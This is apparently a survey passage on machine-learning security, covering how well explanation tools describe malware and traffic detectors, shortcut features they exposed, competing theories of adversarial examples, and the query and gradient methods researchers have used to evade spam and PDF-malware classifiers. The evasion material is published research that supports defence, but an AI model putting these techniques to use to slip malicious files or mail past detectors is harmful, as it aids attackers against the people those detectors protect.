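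When an explanation lists ten features with small credits, an analyst cannot tell from the list alone whether the detector uses ten separate properties of the file or one property that appears in the data as ten features.

### How far the tools agree

Warnecke and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four neural networks. Two of the networks detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files and one finds vulnerabilities in source code. The methods were gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP, LRP and LEMNA. LRP passes the score backwards through the network's layers while keeping its total constant, and LEMNA fits a mixture of linear models instead of a single one.

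One test removed the features that a method ranked highest and tracked how quickly the network lost confidence in its original verdict. The faster the drop, the better the method had picked out what mattered. Another test ran each method three times on the same input and compared the top features, usually the top ten. These are the averages over the four networks:

| Method | Needs the model's internals | Area under the confidence curve (lower is better) | Overlap between runs |
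|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| LRP | yes | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | no | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Gradients | yes | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | no | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | no | 0.823 | 0.279 |

The three methods that use the model's internals are deterministic, so they give the same explanation every time. The others rely on random alterations, and on average fewer than half of their top features recurred between runs. They were least consistent on the network that reads an app's raw instructions, where the overlap for SHAP was 0.007. Part of this instability probably comes from too small a sample, since LIME and LEMNA used only 500 altered copies and some apps have more than 500,000 features. The removal test may favour integrated gradients somewhat, because it mostly removes features by setting them to zero, which is also that method's usual baseline.

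Some inputs got no usable explanation. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA can identify which features matter only if some of the altered copies of an input receive the opposite verdict. In one of the Android detectors, a few features make an app look malicious, and deleting features from a harmless app almost always leaves it classified as harmless. Only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their altered copies classified as malicious. By that 5% standard, more than 65% of the whole dataset had degenerate explanations, such as a list of zeros.

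Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, judged LIME and SHAP more favourably. They trained random forests to recognise Android malware from 295 features that earlier research had linked to malicious behaviour. They compared LIME, SHAP and LEMNA with Anchor and LORE, which express explanations as if-then rules. For each app, they measured the overlap between the methods' top features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was below 0.3 on every dataset. In one app, the permission to read text messages was evidence of malware according to LIME but evidence against it according to SHAP.

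To test stability, Fan and colleagues trained forests of 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees, which behaved almost identically, and explained the same apps with each. The overlap between explanations was around 0.85 for LIME and SHAP but below 0.4 for LEMNA. For one app, LORE's rule with 99 trees required that the app not call a certain function for sending text messages, while its rule with 100 trees required that the app call it. Such a rule looks like one an analyst might write, but it is much less dependable.

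Warnecke and colleagues measured stability by repeating the explanation of a single model, while Fan and colleagues changed the model slightly. The second test should be at least as hard, since the random alterations can vary there too, yet LIME and SHAP did far better in it. The type of model or the way each team set up the sampling is a likelier cause than the smaller number of features, because LIME's overlap was only 0.446 on the PDF detector, which has 135 features. An analyst can therefore infer little about how stable LIME or SHAP will be on one detector from its score on another.

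Fan and colleagues also checked whether changing the top features altered the verdict. LIME did best, as changing enough of its top features flipped nearly every verdict. Both studies thus favour LIME among the methods that work without access to the model, although Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or LRP when an analyst has access.

In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) asked security experts to judge some explanations, which neither of the studies above did. One network detected anomalies in the logs of a distributed file system. For a sequence of ten events that it had flagged, three explanation methods ranked the first event as contributing most to the verdict, while others counted it as evidence against the verdict. An expert with more than ten years' experience said that the first event should not have ranked highly,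 and wanted to know the confidence of each method's ranking.

A second expert reviewed explanations of a PDF malware detector that was 99.6% accurate. The expert would have kept only the methods that ranked certain image properties first, but was also interested in a feature from SHAP's list that had never seemed to be a sign of malware. Bhusal and colleagues rated the explanations' usefulness for action as low for the logs and low to medium for the PDF files. One expert per task is very little evidence. An expert can also judge only whether an explanation is plausible, and an accurate explanation of a detector that relies on something irrelevant should look wrong.

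The run-to-run variation that Warnecke and colleagues found comes from random sampling. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, computes each feature's credit without sampling. Many malware detectors are boosted trees, which have no usable gradients, so SHAP has remained the standard tool for them despite its poor results on neural networks. But the work of Mohseni and colleagues implies that an explanation can be identical on every run and still credit features that the detector ignores.

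### Shortcuts that the tools have exposed

Despite these weaknesses, explanation tools have repeatedly shown that detectors rely on shortcut features, which correlate with the label in the training data but play no part in the harm. Warnecke and colleagues found such features in all four systems they studied. The PDF detector gave weight to the number of page boxes in US letter format, and the vulnerability finder gave weight to semicolons and brackets. One Android detector treated a combination of three very common properties, including the use of a touchscreen, as a sign that an app was harmless.

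The same tools also showed signs that a detector had learned to recognise harmful behaviour. In every sample from one family of Android malware, integrated gradients and LRP highlighted the same sequence of instructions, part of the code that intercepts text messages and calls. A detector can therefore rely on shortcuts for some verdicts and on harmful behaviour for others.

Jacobs and colleagues used TRUSTEE to examine published models for network traffic, including a neural network that distinguished virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each session. TRUSTEE's decision tree used only three tests, each on a single byte, and matched all of the network's classifications on the test data. None of the three bytes had anything to do with VPNs. About 90% of the VPN samples lacked a header that all the non-VPN samples had, so the same position in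 the file held different kinds of information in the two classes.

The researchers then replaced the three bytes in the VPN samples with values typical of other traffic. If the network worked as the tree described, it would have misclassified all of these samples. But its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when there are no errors, stayed at 0.955 because the network could use other shortcuts. The score dropped to 0.398 only when the researchers altered the first 128 bytes. The tree had correctly identified a shortcut in the data, but its perfect fidelity did not mean that it described how the network worked.

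A second case involved Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak data from its memory. All the Heartbleed examples in the training data came from connections that stayed open unusually long, and TRUSTEE's trees used features that reflected this. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but ended the connections normally. The random forest, which had detected every Heartbleed attack in the original test data, missed all 1,000.

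The third model classified attacks using 4,480 features, each a single bit from the packets' headers. According to the tree, it relied mainly on a counter that limits how long a packet may travel. In the training data, all the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic came from inside it, so the counter's value correlated closely with the type of traffic. Its starting value also depends on the sender's operating system, which made one kind of attack easy to separate from the rest. After the researchers removed this counter and other prominent features and retrained the model, its F1 score was still 0.990. On traffic from a university campus, the average F1 score across classes fell to 0.282, and the model recognised none of 1,344 attempts to overload a service. The labels for the campus traffic came from Suricata, a rule-based detector.

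These results are strong because each explanation led to an experiment on the model itself. They do not show how common the problem is, since Jacobs and colleagues could examine only the few models whose code and data were public.

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, applied TRUSTEE to Windows malware to study packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code until it runs. Software companies pack programs to protect them, and malware authors do it to hide what is inside. If most of the malware in a dataset is packed and most harmless programs are not, a detector can score well by recognising packing.

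Mohammed and Zhang built six collections of 8,792 programs. Half of each collection was packed malware, and the share of harmless programs that were packed rose from none to all across the six collections. They trained a neural network five times on each collection, extracted the top features with TRUSTEE, and examined by hand where these features occurred in the files. They report that 85–90% of the features TRUSTEE marked as important did not reflect malicious behaviour.

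In the first collection, where all the malware was packed and none of the harmless programs were, the top feature in four of the five runs was a pattern that a common compiler leaves in unpacked code. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless programs and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. Once harmless programs were packed too, the network relied mainly on traces of digital signatures, which most of the malware lacked. Removing one shortcut from the data led the network to use another, as in the third case that Jacobs and colleagues studied.

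The 85–90% figure is uncertain because Mohammed and Zhang give no count to support it, and it depends on their own judgment of which features reflect behaviour. None of the six collections contained unpacked malware, so the study cannot show what a detector learns when trained on both packed and unpacked examples of each class. A missing signature is also a borderline case, since it does no harm but is a reasonable cause for suspicion.

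The study does not report the fidelity of its trees either, which matters most for its test on *EMBER*. In two of the three runs there, the tree used only one feature, and it was a different feature each time. A detector that is more than 95% accurate is unlikely to depend on one imported function, so these trees may be poor imitations of it. Mohammed and Zhang also have weak evidence for their conclusion that XGBoost relies on the same shortcuts as the neural network. The importance scores they print for the two models on the first collection are identical to the third decimal in all five runs, which is unlikely for two different models. The study's safest finding is that the top features changed with the make-up of the training data.

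### Explanations at the analyst's desk

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories tested whether explanations help the people who handle alerts. They added TreeSHAP to the software of an 11-person team that was already using a malware classifier. For each file, a chart showed the ten features that most influenced the verdict. The software recorded what the analysts opened, for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it.

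The classifier raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to events that needed further investigation. They opened the older explanation display in 2 of the 9 events before the change and the new one in 2 of the 8 events after it. Only one analyst answered the survey about trust and satisfaction. The researchers called the deployment a failure for this task.

This was partly because the chart was in a folding menu in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training session. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues also concluded that they had misjudged the analysts' work. The analysts had several detectors, whose results often conflicted, and they could inspect the suspicious file directly. Working out why one detector had classified a file as it did was seldom the quickest way to a decision. The trial recorded too few events to show whether explanations improve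 the decisions of analysts who read them. It is better evidence that analysts under time pressure will not look for them.

The team then interviewed three people who built, maintained or supported the classifier. They had more use for explanations, because their work included finding wrong verdicts and deciding which files to add to the training data. Warnecke and colleagues and Jacobs and colleagues found their shortcuts through the same kind of work. All three interviewees said the display lacked a measure of the model's confidence. It listed ten features but gave no total for the rest, so a reader could not tell whether a file was far from the boundary or just across it.

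## Why do small changes carry an input across the boundary?

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that accurate image classifiers misclassify images after changes too small for a person to see. They suggested that the misclassified images might form tiny pockets, spread among all possible images as densely as fractions are among the real numbers. Test images would then almost never fall in a pocket, although every image would have one nearby. But this doesn't explain why training would create such pockets. It also fits poorly with later measurements by Paiton and colleagues, which showed that the boundary is close to an image in many directions, not only at a few sharp spikes. Researchers have since proposed other explanations and tested them almost entirely on images.

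### Many small effects add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a simple linear score is enough to cause the problem. Suppose someone may change every feature by at most e. The worst they can do is move each feature in whichever direction lowers the score, and the score then falls by

e × ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ| )

If e = 0.05 and the average absolute weight is 0.01, the score falls by 0.05 with 100 features and by 5 with 10,000. An input that scores 1 above the threshold therefore stays above it with 100 features but falls below it with 10,000, although no feature changes by more than 0.05 in either case.

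Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all 10,000 weights have size 0.01 and each feature goes up or down by 0.05 at random, the score typically moves by 0.05 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth of the worst case. A classifier can therefore classify noisy pictures correctly and still fail on deliberately altered ones. Training on noise helps little for the same reason. Networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits with random noise added still misclassified 86% to 90% of deliberately altered digits.

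Neural networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from units that behave linearly over wide ranges of input, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that a change calculated as if the network were linear would often fool it. On the MNIST digits, such changes raised one network's error rate from about 1% to 89.4%. The changes were visible, since each pixel could move by a quarter of its range, but people could still read the digits easily.

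The linear account would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so the same change lowers the score in both. In one test, a deep network and a linear classifier chose the same wrong class for 84.6% of the altered digits that both misclassified. A third kind of model, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases.

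### Where the linear account falls short

The calculation above keeps the average weight at 0.01 however many features there are. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues point out that weights usually shrink as the number of inputs grows. Engineers set starting weights in proportion to 1/√n so that signals stay the same size from layer to layer. If the typical weight is 0.1 for 100 features and 0.01 for 10,000, the worst-case fall grows from 0.5 to 5, a tenfold increase instead of a hundredfold one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that most common network designs show this square-root growth before training. In their experiments it persisted after training, but faded when they penalised steep slopes strongly enough.

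In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that the fall in the score matters only relative to the score itself, which may also grow with the number of features. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers misclassified 99% of the digits only when the average change reached about 0.16 per pixel, even though the larger digits had more than 50 times as many pixels. Enlarging a picture adds pixels but hardly any information, so the experiment does not show what happens when the extra features carry information of their own.

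Their second example shows that a linear classifier with many inputs can resist small changes. Each picture has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these pictures gives the left half no weight and every pixel on the right equal weight. To change its classification, someone would have to turn the right half grey, which is an obvious change because it moves 5,000 pixels by half their range.

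Tanay and Griffin think small changes can carry an input across the boundary when the boundary tilts towards the data. Suppose harmful inputs have x = 1 and harmless ones have x = −1, while a second feature, y, stays within 0.01 of zero in the training data. A classifier could flag inputs when x is positive or when x + 20y is positive. Both rules are always right on such data, because 20y is at most 0.2 in size, so accuracy on it cannot distinguish them. A harmful input with y = 0 has to move by 1 to reach the first boundary, but lowering y by 0.05 is enough to reach the second. Tanay and Griffin found that penalising large weights during training limits the tilt.

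*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a general condition for fooling linear classifiers. If a classifier labels an input x by the sign of w·x, then x lies at a distance of |w·x| / ‖w‖ from the classifier's boundary. A change that fools the classifier exists if this distance is smaller than the distance from x to the true boundary between the classes. Such a change can also exist when the classifier's boundary is farther away than the true one, provided the angle between the two boundaries is large enough.

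Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are close to linear between a picture and its altered version. They computed every linear piece that the straight line between the two crosses. The line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Along this line, the slope differed from its value at the original picture by more than 250% on average. This is strong evidence against the linear account for the networks they examined. Yet Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the slope at the original picture predicted the average damage well. Both findings can be true if the slope varies a lot but mostly keeps the same direction. The linear calculation would then be a good way to find altered pictures without fully explaining why they exist.

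Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of the data. For one artificial dataset, they proved an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest misclassified point that depends only on the model's error rate. The networks they trained came close to this limit, so making them more robust would require lowering their error rate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues doubt that such results apply to photographs, because the proofs require data that spread evenly in many directions, and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

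### Patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that much of classifiers' vulnerability to small changes comes from predictive patterns in the data. Classifiers are trained to use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can perceive it. Some of these patterns are so faint that a tiny change reverses them, and a classifier that relies on them then changes its prediction even though the picture looks the same.

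In their definition, a feature f is any number that one can compute from an input, which includes complicated patterns as well as single measurements. The label y is +1 or −1, and f has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y × f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ(x):

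E[ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful, meaning that it agrees with the correct label on average, but permitted changes to the input can remove or reverse that agreement. Suppose two features both have an average agreement of 0.5, and permitted changes can lower it by 0.1 for one and by 0.7 for the other. The first falls to 0.4 and remains useful, while the second falls to −0.2 and points to the wrong label on average. Ordinary training treats them alike because both start at 0.5.

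To show that real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, for example of a dog, and altered it slightly so that a trained network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting collection is simply mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary pictures with correct labels:

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
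|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class given one fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. If every dog in the training data has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The score of 43.7% in the last row therefore means that the alterations contained patterns that also help to recognise real cats.

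Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the alterations had also strengthened patterns that people can see. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the version with random labels, but only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the version with fixed labels. Visible patterns may therefore explain part of the 63.3% accuracy from random labels, but Goh found no sign that they explain the 43.7% from fixed labels.

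A new network learns nothing useful from some other alterations. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered pictures so that they fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These pictures fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary alterations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these pictures, the new network scored 2.5% on correctly labelled pictures, compared with 23.7% for ordinary alterations, because it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

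Nakkiran also showed that wrong labels can make a classifier fragile. The task was to tell black pictures from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the pictures. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand very large changes to the pictures. A network trained on 10,000 examples was also robust after one pass through the data. But once it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of the examples, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel changed its classification of almost every test picture.

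In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had never meant that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature, only that removing a model's defects would not eliminate adversarial examples while such features remain. Nakkiran's experiments do not refute that narrower claim.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful non-robust features are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained networks by four methods, three of which learn from pictures without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts. On CIFAR-10, robust features alone gave at least 79% of the accuracy of full pictures with every method, while non-robust features gave only 31% with the least favourable one. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, which weakens the claim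 that they capture something essential about cats and dogs. The result matters less for a detector trained on labelled files, because non-robust features worked well in training with labels.

### More concepts than dimensions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with m units produces m numbers for each input, and many researchers think that a network represents a concept, such as "written in French", as a direction in this m-dimensional space. At most m directions can all be at right angles. If concepts seldom occur together, however, a network can store more than m of them by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition. The cost is interference, because activating one concept slightly changes the reading of others:

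reading of concept j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other concepts i

Here aᵢ is how strongly the input activates concept i, and vᵢ is that concept's direction, with length 1.

Suppose a mail detector has a layer with two units that stores three concepts as directions: "fraudulent offer", "written in French" and "contains a table". If the directions are 120 degrees apart, each pair has an overlap of −0.5. When only "fraudulent offer" is active, an activation of 1 gives a reading of 1. If the other two concepts are each active at 0.6, the reading drops to 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. French and tables lower the reading only because three directions cannot all be perpendicular in a layer with two units, not because they are evidence of honesty.

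Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that such interference might cause adversarial examples, according to Gorton and Lewis's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Gorton and Lewis tested the idea with toy networks that had to compress 100 concepts into 20 units and then reconstruct them. These networks pack in more concepts when the concepts are rarer, so Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition by varying rarity across 30 networks. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to worst-case changes to their inputs, except that vulnerability dipped where concepts had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Rarity also alters the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the effect look smaller.

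In a test of the reverse direction, adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy networks. These networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so robustness seems to depend on how the concepts are arranged as well as how many there are.

Nobody can set or directly measure the amount of superposition in a real network such as ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of concepts. They reasoned that reconstruction is harder when there is more superposition. The autoencoders made smaller errors on versions of ResNet18 with stronger adversarial training, as the hypothesis predicts.

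Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change to the network that would have this effect, but adversarial training might confine a layer's activations to fewer dimensions, which could make them easier to reconstruct without reducing the overlap between concepts. The experiment also only changes robustness and observes the effect on superposition, so it cannot show that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 harder to fool.

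A further test counted how many dictionary entries a picture activates. In the last layer, ordinary pictures activated 126 on average, pictures altered in many small steps activated 351, and pictures altered in a single step activated 128. The many-step result fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering concepts, but the single-step result does not show this pattern.

The second study, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025), uses a toy task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. Recalculating the correct answer after a change shows whether the change fooled the network or moved the input into another class. When the network's middle layer had as many units as there were classes, none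 of the 1,000 attacks at each tested size of change succeeded. With fewer units than classes, some attacks succeeded, and the success rate rose with the number of classes.

This is the best evidence that superposition can cause the weakness, because removing superposition also eliminated the attacks. The linear account does not fully explain the toy network's vulnerability, because the network is linear throughout, whether or not it has enough units.

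Stevinson and colleagues also calculated the most damaging change from the overlaps between the classes. Its direction closely matched that of the attacks they found by search, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This match is less informative than their result on transfer, because the search follows the slope of the score, which in a linear network depends on the same overlaps. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the two networks arranged their classes differently, and attacks on one fooled the other only 5% of the time. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly the same, and 98% of attacks transferred.

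An attack that makes an image classifier label a truck as a car also changes the scores for horses and ships. Stevinson and colleagues predicted these changes from the overlaps between class directions in the last layer. The correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.89 when the network had only two units to represent ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. The two-unit limit also reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the ten-unit network. In networks without an imposed limit, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.79, and it was highest when a strong penalty on large weights had reduced the number of dimensions the network used. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and they leave open how often it is the main cause in practice.

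### Would someone who could read the model see the weakness?

A linear model can be vulnerable to small changes even if no single weight looks wrong, because the effects of the changes add up. Anyone with the weights can sum their absolute values to see how far small changes could move the score. A tilted boundary is harder to spot, because a weight of 20 on the feature y is alarming only to someone who also knows that y hardly varies in the training data.

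Researchers disagree about whether people can interpret the weights of even a very simple classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and altering the images based on its weights raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They thought people would not readily connect this alteration with the difference between the two digits. Tanay and Griffin recognised the same weights as the average 3 minus the average 7.

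If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a faithful explanation has to include patterns that look like noise. They conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model unless training stops the model from relying on such patterns. However, people may be able to perceive these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would choose for altered images. They did better than chance on most of the images.

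If a network stores concepts in overlapping directions, which is called superposition, a complete list of its concepts and their directions would let someone calculate every overlap and see which concepts interfere. The names of the concepts would not be enough, since nothing about "written in French" suggests a connection with fraud. No one has such a list for a real network. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability to small changes, research on readable networks and on robust ones has largely the same goal. They expect that achieving either would make a network less capable, because it would store fewer concepts in the same space.

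### What carries over to security data

Someone trying to evade a detector can make large, visible changes as long as the input still does its harm. A scammer can add whole paragraphs to an email, and few people ever look at a program's bytes. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the small changes studied in image research are a very small part of what models should withstand.

The account of Ilyas and colleagues is the easiest to adapt, because Δ(x) can be any set of permitted changes. For a mail filter, it can contain every edit that leaves the fraudulent offer intact. Suppose "meeting" occurs in 40% of honest mails and 5% of scams. The word helps tell them apart, but any scammer can type it, and if they all did, it would be more common in scams than in honest mail. "Meeting" is then a non-robust feature, even though everyone can see it. The shortcut features that explanation tools have found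 in malware detectors are also non-robust wherever an attacker can change them without breaking the program. Whether an attacker can do this has to be checked in real files.

The linear calculation also applies here, but the sum should include only the permitted changes. In the toy mail filter, a sender who can only add words can lower the score by at most 1.8, the combined weight of "meeting" and "regards". This is too little to move a mail with "prize", "award" and "urgent" across the boundary, since its score falls only from 5.1 to 3.3. The whole reduction comes from two features, so having thousands of features matters less than it does for images. Boosted trees also add up many contributions, but changing a feature has no effect unless its value crosses a cut-off in one of the trees.

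Boundary tilt may be a greater danger in security than in image recognition. A feature that hardly varies in the training files can acquire a large weight without reducing accuracy, and an attacker may be able to change it by far more than 0.05. Nakkiran's result on wrong labels is also relevant, because malware labels come from antivirus products whose verdicts sometimes change. Both points are inferences from experiments on images and artificial data.

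Superposition has the least support here. The benchmark detector for *EMBER2024* is made of decision trees, which do not store concepts as directions. A neural network that only separates harmful from harmless files has two classes, so its last layer does not have to fit many class directions into a small space. Interference could still occur in earlier layers, where the network may store hundreds of concepts about a file, but Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary results for those layers, all from image classifiers.

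## How can attackers cross a boundary they cannot read?

An attacker needs only one input that passes the detector and still does its harm. Finding one takes much less knowledge than mapping the boundary. Suppose the toy mail filter blocks a scam containing "prize" and "urgent", and the sender discovers that it gets through once "meeting" is added. The sender still doesn't know the threshold, any of the weights, or that the filter also reacts to "award".

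Early formal work assumed a much better informed attacker. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer knows every weight in the filter. The spammer makes the least burdensome change that gets a mail delivered, or no change if the burden would outweigh the benefit of delivery. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that neither side was likely to know so much in practice, and later studies examined how far an attacker can get with less knowledge.

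### How many queries an attacker needs

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the attacker no weights, only the ability to submit inputs and see the verdicts. Each submission is a query. If x⁰ is the message a spammer would most like to send, the cost of sending x instead is

a(x) = Σ cᵢ × |xᵢ − xᵢ⁰|

where cᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement, for example, would cost the spammer more than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost among all inputs that pass. Lowd and Meek asked whether an attacker can get close to it with polynomially many queries, meaning that the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

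They proved that an attacker can get as close to the minimum as desired when a linear classifier has continuous features. When the features are yes-or-no and every change counts equally, an attacker can always find an evasion that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. In the toy filter, adding "meeting" to the "prize, urgent" scam is one change, the minimum. Adding both "meeting" and "regards" is two changes, exactly the most this guarantee allows.

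Lowd and Meek also proved that with yes-or-no features, deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, even for someone who has all the weights. Suppose the toy filter gave a sixth word a weight of 0.05. This word could change the verdict only in a mail whose other words have weights adding up to more than 2.45 but no more than 2.5. One of the 32 combinations of those words, "prize", "urgent" and "meeting", falls in that range. Checking 32 combinations is easy, but hundreds of features produce far too many to check, and no known shortcut works in every case. An attacker can therefore efficiently find an evasion that needs few changes even when nobody can efficiently work out which features matter.

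Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the result beyond linear classifiers. A class is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a classifier is convex-inducing if at least one of its two classes is convex. Convex-inducing classifiers include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere of normal traffic. Reconstructing such a boundary from queries is hard in general, but Nelson and colleagues proved that an attacker can evade the classifier without doing so. After a number of queries, many different classifiers still fit the answers, but the attacker needs only one input that would evade each of them with close to the smallest possible change to the original input.

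The number of queries an attacker needs depends on which class is convex, on the number of features, D, and on how closely the attacker wants to match the minimum cost. Suppose there are 1,000 features, and the attacker knows the minimum only to within a factor of 100 and wants to come within 10% of it. If the flagged class is convex, the bound of Nelson and colleagues is about 14,000 queries. No method can guarantee success with fewer queries than features, because the answers can then be consistent with two classifiers that share no evasion near the minimum cost. If only the harmless class is convex, as with the sphere of normal traffic, the method of Nelson and colleagues needs on the order of D⁵ queries for each step of the search. This is polynomial in D, but for 1,000 features it comes to 10¹⁵ queries, far more than anyone could send, though a faster method may exist.

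The theorem does not cover the toy network with three units, because neither of its classes is convex. The network flags a mail with five links and no prices, and one with five prices and no links, but passes a mail with two links and three prices, which lies on the straight line between them. The harmless class consists of two separate areas. The image classifiers that Fawzi and colleagues studied probably fall outside the theorem too, since blends of images from one class often fell outside that class.

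Both papers assume generous access for the attacker, who knows which features the classifier uses and can submit any combination of their values, even one that no real email or file could have. They also assume that the classifier answers consistently and does not change or react while the attacker explores. Nelson and colleagues warn that real answers may be noisy or incomplete.

Lowd and Meek tested their theory on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The naive Bayes filter set each word's weight by counting how often the word occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, while the maximum entropy filter fitted all the weights together. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but for most of the search the simulated attacker could change only words from a list. Adding or disguising a word counted as one change.

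| Filter | Word list | Median changes | Median queries | Most queries in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

More than half of the evasions needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% more. These figures exclude the runs in which the search never started, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. The shorter list cut the median number of queries by more than 90% and required only a few more changes, so an attacker loses little by ignoring most of the features the filter uses. Even so, 10,000 test mails that differ by a few words would be conspicuous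 to a provider watching for them. Lowd and Meek had designed their method to be easy to analyse, and expected that knowledge of spam could considerably reduce the number of test mails.

Feedback mattered in these early attacks. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) recounts another result by Lowd and Meek, in which adding random or common words without feedback failed against a naive Bayes filter. This fits the calculation in which random changes to many features mostly cancel out. A spammer who chooses the words better might still succeed.

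Later attacks on more complex detectors get their direction from the model's own gradients, from a substitute model, or from the detector's answers.

### Following the model's own gradients

An attacker who has the model can use its gradients to find the changes that lower the score most, without understanding why they do.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017; first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack detectors of malicious PDF files. They trained linear classifiers, classifiers with curved boundaries and small neural networks on sets of 500 files. They set each detector's threshold to flag 0.5% of harmless files. The simulated attacker could make up to 50 additions to a file but could not remove anything.

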